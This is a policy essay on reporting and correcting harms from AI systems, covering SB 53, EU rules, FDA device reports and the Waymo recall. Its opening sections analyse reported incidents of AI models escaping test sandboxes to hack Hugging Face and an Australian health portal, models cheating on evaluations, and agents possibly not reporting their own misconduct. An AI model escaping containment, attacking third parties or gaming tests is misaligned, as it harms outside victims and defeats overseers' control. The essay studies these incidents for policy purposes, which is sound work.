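Nobody died or was injured, so the triggers for stolen parameters and loss of control don't apply. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, which describes what happened well. But the trigger for catastrophic harm doesn't apply either, because the damage was far below $1 billion.

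That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena go through element by element. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Whether this was deception depends on whether they tried to hide it, which OpenAI's public account left unclear. They may simply have used every available means to complete the task. This happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the models to deceive it or attack a real company.

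Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to meet is that the event materially increased catastrophic risk, because the harm was limited and far from mass injury. This could be argued either way. A model that can leave a sandbox and break into a real company unprompted would presumably be more dangerous if its target were one where a break-in could cause more harm. But many improvements in capability could also make a model more dangerous, and if they all counted, the requirement would exclude very little. The state read the requirement narrowly and concluded that the event had not met the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

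KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the deception trigger and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model under test escaped and injured someone, the loss-of-control trigger would still apply.

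SB 53 does not generally exempt unreleased models, and the official reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The company did not have to report this event mainly because it did not meet the law's definition of harm. Extending the law to unreleased models would therefore not be enough unless the state also lowered the threshold for harm.

A law that covered only products on the market would have a different problem, because it would miss harms from models still being tested. The FDA's reporting rules mainly cover devices already on sale. That is reasonable for bed rails, since a rail that fails in the manufacturer's laboratory cannot hurt a hospital patient. But an AI model being tested can reach strangers through a network. The models most likely to do so may be ones the public does not have yet, because developers test their strongest models before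 release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off.

### Who would have known in time

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack. SB 53 did not require it to, though the Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. When Hugging Face published its account, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one, whereas a nurse who finds a patient caught in a bed rail knows which bed was involved.

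SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the incident sooner than it voluntarily did. The law gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, so even if OpenAI had connected this one to its own models on 16 July, its deadline would have been 31 July, ten days after it went public. New York's 72-hour limit would have been shorter, but it too would have started only once OpenAI had reason to suspect its own models.

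The deadline matters more when a company would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). When KQED published its report, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed none. They may have had no such incidents, or had some and not mentioned them. When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell which is true, and companies that disclose incidents face more criticism than those that don't.

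The delay was much longer after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear about the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

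SB 53 would probably not have closed this gap. If the effects were minor and nobody was injured, only the deception trigger could have applied. A report would also have gone to a California office that may pass reports to the state's governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. The device rules require the hospital or nursing home where the harm occurred to report it, so the report does not depend on the manufacturer. The organisation that ran the Medicare portal could not have made such a report unless it had noticed the agent itself.

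A similar breach of a European health portal might count as a serious incident, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Whether OpenAI would have to report it could depend on what the agent was doing at the time, because the AI Act has an exemption for research.

### The argument over research in Europe

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, a broader question than whether they reported the incidents on time. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argued that the research exemption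 puts such tests outside the law.

The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents attacked a real company, a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the test went wrong without becoming a real-world trial in the legal sense. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models inside a sandbox.

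The exemption makes sense for ordinary laboratory work, because a developer could hardly follow the full rules for every experiment. It is much harder to defend once an experiment has entered someone else's computers. OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. The argument for OpenAI is also weaker if either model was already on the EU market, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have been.

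The European definition of harm is broad enough to include some breaches that injure no one, but if the lawyers are right, Article 55 might not cover models in internal use, which are the most likely to cause such breaches. SB 53 covers those models, but few of the incidents they cause would qualify for reporting. The Hugging Face intrusion might therefore not have to be reported under either law.

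### The case for narrow triggers

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that required companies to report a wider range of events than California's law does. It could have required a report on an event that had not yet led to harm, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced New York's criteria for reporting with California's.

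Hochul had a point about specificity, because a company that faces a fine for not reporting needs to know what it must report. The original bill required companies to report certain events, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have avoided the argument over whether OpenAI's models were deceptive, but the lawyers could still have argued over whether there was evidence of increased risk.

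A second objection is that a broad trigger would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The evaluation organisation METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena note. If companies had to report every such attempt to the state, a hypothetical developer whose agents carried out a million tasks a day, and tried to get round a restriction in one of every 10,000, would have to report 100 incidents a day.

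The FDA's backlog of malfunction reports in the 1990s supports this worry. Companies filed the reports, but the agency could not use them. A small state office could easily end up in the same position, especially if understanding each AI report required an expert.

Companies may also fear, as hospitals did, that a report will help someone sue them. New York's law does not let private individuals sue over violations, and California exempts the reports from public records requests. But in either state, a victim who sued on other grounds might still be able to use a report in the lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this fear by adopting the FDA's rule that filing a report is not an admission of fault.

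The work of writing the reports is a weaker objection. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A nursing home has to supply more than that in a report about a bed, with far less money and expertise. Investigating an incident can be expensive, but a developer whose model has broken into another company's systems would presumably investigate anyway.

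### Wider triggers

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what a regulator could learn from an event. A developer would have to report behaviour that was unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or that showed a failure of safety or security. Loss of control and deception would still be sufficient grounds for a report, but no longer necessary. Their main argument is that the current definition makes a company answer questions that a report is supposed to help answer. The company has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has gone up, before it knows whether to report.

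This argument is persuasive about the existing trigger, but "unexpected" would be hard to enforce as the replacement because a developer could always claim that it had expected its model to misbehave. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the definition through regulations as it learns which events matter. The FDA has a limited version of this power. It can ask manufacturers in writing for five-day reports on a particular type of event. Such a request is specific enough for manufacturers to follow, and the FDA can change what it asks for without a new statute.

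They would also handle the flood of reports by requiring less information about each event. Companies could send a simple notice first and the details later, or combine minor incidents in a periodic report with identifying details removed. The hypothetical developer with 100 incidents a day could report a monthly count by type and describe only the unusual ones. The count would be more useful alongside the number of tasks the agents had carried out, which the developer would know. The FDA never had a comparable figure for the number of patients behind raised rails.

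OpenAI has proposed something narrower. On 21 August 2026, Constantin reports, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it would cover some near misses. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion and may fit the Medicare breach.

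But it is also modelled on the kind of incident that OpenAI had already had to disclose. It would not include the chatbot death, which involved no security controls. It would not clearly include an escape that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July either, in which another unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That event would go unreported unless the model bypassed GitHub's security, although it was the kind of warning people would want before the next model escaped.

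Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 has a milder form of the same weakness. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he asked for advice on redefining critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control events, among them those that large developers had recently reported. Such a list would be clear and would probably cover a repeat of July's events, but whether it covered anything new would depend on how wide the range was.

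The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). They were still proposals in early December, so the 2025 definition remained in force.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy when it is too early to know which rules will work. On that view, the law should require companies to report the widest range of incidents now, while regulators know least, and the range could narrow as regulators learn which reports are useless, but SB 53 started with a narrow range. The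 first yearly summary under the law is due from 1 January 2027. A low count in it would be poor evidence that frontier models behaved well in 2026, because the law would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

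## Who notices a harm caused by an AI system, and what a report must say

A wider duty to report helps only if someone notices the harm and connects it with an AI system. When a bed harmed a patient, a nurse could usually do both. A chatbot or an AI agent leaves a record of text and actions, but that record is usually held by a company that doesn't know whether anyone was harmed.

### Who is in the nurse's position

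Some harms from AI are about as easy to notice as an entrapment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Staff would notice that the next time they tried to work, and they would probably know which system had access. Car crashes are visible too, and transport regulators already investigate some of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how a researcher used regulators' published investigations to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Most of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, have no comparable published investigation.

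Other harms look like ordinary misfortune, because missed diagnoses, refused loans and suicides also happen when no AI is involved. Someone who is refused a loan may not know that software made the decision, and cannot tell whether an applicant with the same finances was approved. Several people may each see part of what happened.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
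| Developer | Conversations and actions on its own servers, and the model version | What happened to the person afterwards |
| Deployer | Its own instructions and settings, and its customers' complaints | Similar cases at other deployers |
| User or other affected person | The harm | What went wrong in the system, or even that there was one |
| Doctor or coroner | The injury or the cause of death | The conversation, unless someone hands over the phone |

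Developers and deployers see even less when the AI system is an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many companies monitor the AI systems they run but might not see an agent's effects further down the line. It suggests giving agents tools to file incident reports. That could help when an agent runs into a fault in someone else's system, but an agent that has misbehaved may not report its own conduct reliably.

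Some harms can't be noticed by any one of the people affected. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 1,901 AI incidents by where the harm first arose, and its coding rules recognise harm that exists only in aggregate. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 12% of reliable applicants from one district and 6% from another. Each refusal letter looks normal, and only someone who can compare thousands of them would see the difference.

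### Failures that monitors miss

Developers and deployers rely on automated monitors as well as complaints. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring.

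It is such a sign, but these incidents were service failures rather than injuries. About half of the severe ones involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output from the model. Immaturity also explains some of the gap, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The figures are nearly three years old.

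The study is still relevant to harm, because software can detect an outage much more easily than a bad answer. A failed request returns an error, whereas a monitor that counts errors records dangerous medical advice as a successful reply. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported the bad outputs. Making the monitors more sensitive would also add false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the AI alerts, compared with 3.8% for other services.

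Users therefore need somewhere to report. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly mention reporting channels. The other five may have channels that their policies don't mention. Wei and Heim add that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred, so a developer may receive a complaint without learning that anyone was in danger.

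### AI-enabled medical devices in the FDA's files

MAUDE, the FDA database of bed entrapment reports, also holds reports on medical devices that use AI. Those reports therefore show directly whether a system built for physical products can record an algorithm's errors.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microorganisms in patients' samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The count is weak evidence of which devices are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each one, and the two manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

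Many of the reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts Babic and colleagues give for that item come to 65%. Some of the difference may also come from the mix of products rather than from AI. A person who uses a glucose meter at home has no hospital risk manager to fill in the form, and in one case the manufacturer noted that the user had refused to help it investigate.

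Both reports filed as deaths concerned the glucose meter. One caller said her husband's death was unrelated to it. In the other case, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the meter had contributed. So in 13 years, these files contained no death that anyone had convincingly traced to an AI-enabled device. Such deaths may be rare, or a death after a wrong reading or a missed diagnosis may look like a death from the disease.

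In one report, a missed diagnosis came to light only because the patient had a later scan. The hospital patient had a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019, then developed serious chest pain, and the scan showed that the first result had been wrong. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

The FDA's reporting categories are a separate problem. Its form classes each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and more detailed codes describe what went wrong. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions. It lists 17 reports coded as an error in calculating a parameter, six as intermittent execution of a program or algorithm, and four as a failure to execute. These codes can record that a program crashed or miscalculated,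 but they do not fit a program that runs without a fault and still gives wrong results for a certain kind of patient. At the top level, a single code covers all software problems, whether or not the software uses AI.

Babic and colleagues give an example of an error that no individual report could capture. A device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have the disease. If the estimates were accurate, about 80 would. No single healthy patient can show that the device is badly wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being well. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA a quarterly update on changes in training data, in the patients on whom hospitals use the device, and in performance. These updates would catch some errors that no nurse or patient could see, if the manufacturer collects the true diagnoses to compare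 with the device's estimates.

Recalls suggest that manufacturers do find problems in other ways. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, a search found no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in the databases of 18 European countries. The search used manufacturer and device names, so it may have missed some. But if most of the 22 had no report or notice, the manufacturer often knew of a fault that no public report had mentioned.

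### Lawsuits over chatbots

Consumer chatbots are not usually medical devices, so much of what the public knows about the harm they may do comes from lawsuits and the press. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists recent suits alleging that AI systems wrongly denied insurance claims for critical care and that a chatbot's dialogue was dangerous, for example because it recommended violence. A court may reject these allegations, or the parties may settle before it decides. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements to hide defects from the public.

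A plaintiff who has the conversation record can prove what a chatbot wrote, but proving that the words caused a death or injury is much harder. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users, and 14 in every 100,000 of them take their own lives each year, which is roughly the rate in the United States. About 1,400 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 70 more deaths, but nobody could tell from an individual case whether it was one of the 70. Deaths from bed rail entrapment are easier to attribute, because a person found dead with their neck caught in a rail has rarely died of something else.

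A developer's own usage figures would help only in part. The number of users who discuss suicide in a given week would show how many people are at risk while using the product, which is a kind of denominator, but not how many the chatbot had harmed, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for help and some may get it. Comparing model versions would give better evidence. If dangerous replies became three times as common on the day a developer updated the model for everyone, a change in the users' state of mind would be an unlikely explanation.

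### Seven details about a bed and their AI counterparts

After years of reports that left out essential information, the FDA asked in its 2006 guidance for seven details about any entrapment. Most of these details have a reasonable counterpart in an AI system.

| Detail about the bed | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Zone where the person got caught | What the system did or failed to do, and at which step |
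| Part of the body | Kind of harm, and who suffered it |
| Position of the rail (raised or lowered) | Safeguards active at the time |
| Type of rail | Model and exact version |
| Position of the bed's adjustable sections | Instructions, settings and permissions |
| Mattress | Connected tools, data sources and stored memory |
| Size of the gap | No direct counterpart; the conversation record or log of actions comes closest |

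The most useful comparison is the mattress, which often came from a different company than the bed, so each maker could say its own product was sound. A deployer that connects a model to an old customer database creates the same problem. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for hospitals that review failures of clinical AI, would therefore have investigators record where the system's data came from and whether any of it was missing, outdated or contradictory. They would also compare the approved use with the actual use, since a doctor may have used a consumer chatbot that the hospital never approved.

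The seven details do not include the user's situation, although the FDA's standard form asks for a patient's age and weight. The user's situation matters more for a chatbot, because the same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

The exact version matters because a developer that still has it, along with the full conversation, can re-enact what happened, as Parker and Miles did with the bed deaths, and can do so a thousand times. If the model gives the dangerous reply in 30 of 1,000 repetitions, designers can work to reduce that rate. It is perhaps the closest equivalent to the width of a gap in a bed, though it does not show what rate would be acceptable.

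### An invented report

The following invented report describes a near miss at a clinic where an AI assistant answers patients' messages. The last column uses Sidhu and colleagues' idea that reporters should mark information as known, estimated or unknown.

| Item | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Told a patient she could take ibuprofen for knee pain | Known |
| Harm | None. A pharmacist stopped the sale because she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding | Known |
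| Model and version | "Model A", version of 3 March | Known |
| Instructions | Answer routine questions, check the medication list first, refer emergencies to a nurse | Known |
| Connected data | The clinic's medication list, last updated 11 weeks earlier, before a hospital prescribed the warfarin | Known |
| Permissions | Could read the list and reply without staff approval | Known |
| Safeguards active | A check for drug interactions, which covered only drugs on the list | Known |
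| User's situation | Aged 74, home from hospital for about nine days, did not mention warfarin | Estimated |
| Conversation record | Kept by the clinic; the patient agrees to its use | Known |
| Similar cases | Not yet searched for | Unknown |

The details suggest that the problem was the medication list, because the model followed its instructions and the safeguard checked every drug it had on record. A report that said only "AI gave dangerous medical advice" would lead readers to suspect the model instead. Without any change by the developer, the clinic could fix the problem by having the assistant ask each patient about new prescriptions.

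No single person could have written this report on the day. The pharmacist recognized the danger but had not seen the list, and the clinic's software received a reply that agreed with the list. To address this, Sidhu and colleagues propose linking an initial report to later ones through a shared number. But their template requires the model's name and version in the initial report and does not offer "unknown" as an answer. A pharmacist or a bereaved parent is unlikely to know the version and would have to guess or give up on the report.

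Existing and proposed forms differ in how much they ask for at the start. According to one comparison, the European Commission's template begins with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. The common framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has 29 criteria and asks from the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake. The Commission's open questions are easier to answer for someone who has just discovered the harm, while the OECD's categories are easier to count later. The OECD's questions about autonomy and interacting systems would also reveal the clinic's outdated list. A short first report followed by a structured second one would keep most of the benefits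 of both.

### Which events to report, and to whom

Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, while users, deployers and others could report less serious ones voluntarily. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a combination of reporting channels and a safety board to investigate significant incidents. Its 2025 proposal would impose a much broader reporting duty than Gailmard's. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it would require reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses.

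Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A narrow reporting duty would therefore miss most of the warnings, but a duty covering all of them could overwhelm the agency, as malfunction reports once overwhelmed the FDA. Gailmard's approach is the safer way to begin, provided the voluntary channel is easy enough for a pharmacist to use between customers.

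There is less agreement about who should receive the reports. Gailmard and colleagues would use existing agencies where possible, so reports of failures in AI-enabled medical devices would go to the FDA and those in aviation to the aviation system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also argues that existing regulators could act on many of the risks that reports uncover. Gailmard and two of her co-authors contributed to both works, so their agreement is not independent. The approach suits the clinic's case, but no existing agency is an obvious recipient for reports about a companion chatbot.

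The best-known alternative is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would work for AI. The railway version, which NASA also runs, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies, and some later withdrew. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

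Immunity also works differently for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument tells the regulator something it would never have learned otherwise, and granting that pilot immunity does little harm to public safety. If a developer could escape penalties for a death by reporting it first, the law would deter much less. Deterrence seems to matter, since a study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Gailmard's "safe harbour" is meant to balance disclosure and deterrence by protecting companies that report promptly and openly, but not those guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct.

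Wei and Heim propose separating the two aims. A regulator would receive mandatory reports of serious harm and could punish companies, while a neutral body would collect voluntary reports from employees, users and others to learn from them. For AI, this seems better than a single system for both. An engineer who has seen a safeguard fail could tell the neutral body without handing evidence to the regulator that could fine their employer, and the company would still have to report a death.

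### Confidential or public

In August 2026 an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would let organisations learn from AI security incidents in confidence (Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026)). SAFE would be a third kind of recipient for reports, separate from regulators and neutral government bodies. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026)). Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, if security allows.

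These deadlines are demanding, and a report published within 30 days would give the public more than California's law will. But SAFE covers cyber incidents, so neither the clinic's near miss nor a death after long chatbot use would probably qualify. It would also bind only the companies that join. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government authority. By that definition, SAFE is mainly a way of sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that confusing information sharing with incident reporting can produce mechanisms that do neither well. The danger is that legislators may see an industry exchange and conclude that a duty to report is unnecessary.

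Keeping some security flaws secret until the company has fixed them is justified, because publishing them earlier could help an attacker. The case for secrecy is much weaker for most other hazards. Describing the outdated medication list, for example, would help other clinics and be of almost no use to an attacker. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public at least some access to their data.

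Companies have so far disclosed little voluntarily. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has recorded public responses from the developers and deployers named in its entries. Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents, though companies may have responded in places the database's editors did not check. They also found, more tentatively, that organisations harmed by AI tended to get a more substantial response than individual users did. A system that relies on voluntary responses would therefore probably serve the clinic's patient less well than the clinic itself.

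Companies' main fear is being sued. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one policy analyst who warned that reporting could lead to lawsuits. It also quotes a member of the Future Society, a policy organisation, who argued that a well-designed system would reduce the risk because a company has to show that it acted reasonably. Either could be right, depending on what the company does after it reports. A prompt report is good evidence of reasonable conduct if a repair follows, but six months of inaction after a report suggests that the company acted unreasonably.

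### One fault in many conversations

A bed traps one person at a time, so the FDA could treat each entrapment as one event, but a single fault in an AI model can affect thousands of people in a day. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeated failures, or harm from one model across many deployments, as one incident or many.

The answer can determine whether the law applies. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident. If one fault in a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 homes over a year, a developer could argue that these were 60 incidents, each far below the threshold.

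If every conversation counted as a separate incident, one fault in a popular product could swamp the register. The FDA partly solves this problem for devices by letting manufacturers send grouped summaries of certain malfunctions. Of the 903 AI-enabled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible for this. An AI register could give each fault one reference number and a running count of affected conversations, with a separate report for every death or serious injury. Readers would then see that there was one fault to fix and how widely it had spread.

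### Searching the logs

After one reported harm, an AI developer or deployer with logs can search them for other conversations where the same conditions occurred. A bed manufacturer that learned of one death could not check every other bed for a gap that had opened in the night, and the FDA never had a rate for how often this happened. After the clinic's near miss, its software supplier could search for other conversations in which the assistant recommended a painkiller while the medication list was more than a month old. If it found 40 among 200,000 conversations, the rate would be one in 5,000.

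The search would still not show who took the tablets. Someone would have to contact the 40 patients to find out, which a clinic can do but an anonymous chatbot service often cannot.

It also means looking through private conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify users even after a company has replaced their names with codes. They accept that keeping less data makes an incident harder to reconstruct. A company could compromise by deleting ordinary logs after a fixed period, preserving the relevant ones as soon as a report arrives, and having software search them first so that staff read only the conversations that match. The period would have to be long enough for families to find out what happened. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and a mother opens her son's phone three months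 after his death, the copy on the phone may be the only one left.

A company's incentive not to search its conversations may be a bigger obstacle than privacy. Each of the 40 matching conversations could lead to a legal claim, and the search proves that the company knew about them. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear that a court will see them. Carmakers have also exploited vague reporting rules by denying that a defect was related to safety, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same defect.

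If companies must report only the harms they know about, they therefore have a reason not to look for them, unless the law also requires them to look. SAFE would require participating companies to preserve detailed records of what went wrong, Axios reports. A law could go further and require companies to search their conversation logs after any credible report of serious harm, then report how many conversations they searched and how many matched. A regulator could check the search by planting a few test conversations in advance and seeing whether the company found them. None of this would work for an open-weight model run on a private computer, because its developer has no logs to search and the only record may be on the computer of the person who was harmed.

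## Correcting or withdrawing an AI system after harm

A log search may show that an assistant gave 40 patients the same bad advice, but someone still has to stop it from giving that advice to more patients. With a bed, preventing further harm meant sending out a technician or persuading the owner to stop using it. A company can correct an AI system in several ways, although people rarely call these corrections recalls.

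| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions or filters | Developer or deployer | Hours | The model's underlying tendency, which may reappear where the new wording doesn't apply |
| Restore an earlier version | Developer that hosts the model, or a deployer that still has access to the old version | About a day | Any faults of the earlier version |
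| Restrict a feature | Developer or deployer, sometimes on a regulator's order | Hours to days | The fault itself, which returns if the feature does |
| Retire the model | Developer that hosts it | At once in principle, but customers need time to move | Downloaded copies, and any fault that the replacement shares |
| Order a deployer to stop | Regulator or court | Days if the deployer needs a permit, otherwise often much longer | The same model in other deployers' products |

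Whether to correct or withdraw a system depends on which part failed. In the invented clinic case, the supplier could change the assistant's instructions in an afternoon. Retiring the model would not have fixed the problem, because its replacement would have used the same outdated medication list.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States already has mandatory accident reports and recalls for software that drives cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to NHTSA. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 2026 notice, NHTSA decided to keep the order's terms unchanged for now. The order named 106 companies at that time.

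A company must report within five days any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car was driving itself, rather than assisting a driver, the five-day deadline also applies to any crash after which a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes involving self-driving cars go into a monthly report if the expected damage is over $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car hit something rather than being hit.

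The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if all it has is an unverified allegation in a news story or lawsuit. It does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash, which avoids the problem with the deception trigger in California's SB 53. This rule would be harder to copy for chatbots, because a death may come weeks after a conversation, and a window that long would include many deaths in which the chatbot played no part.

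NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours, and publishes the data monthly with some redactions. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism", but it declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require each company to report the total distance its cars drive. It can ask for mileage when it investigates, but the public crash counts, like the FDA's counts of entrapments, lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

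### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented recent recall began with near misses that the order did not cover. In autumn 2025, some driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for school buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Most of the dates below come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

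- **20 August 2025:** Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Most of the fleet gets it in mid-September.
- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds while the bus's stop arm is still out. Waymo's own monitoring detects this.
- **17 October:** NHTSA opens an investigation.
- **30 October:** Waymo decides to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule.
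- **5–17 November:** The correction reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- **10 December:** Waymo files the recall.
- **9 November 2026:** NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the correction worked.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new prediction method, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then move off. The design had not caused this problem before. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

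Waymo had no crash to report under the order because its vehicles had not hit anything. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). In a 24 November email to Waymo, the agency mentioned 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district's buses carried video cameras (Education Week, 2026), so the district could notice violations without relying on Waymo. Few people who deal with a chatbot have an independent record of this kind.

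The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply but did not order it to. Waymo refused because it believed the correction was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

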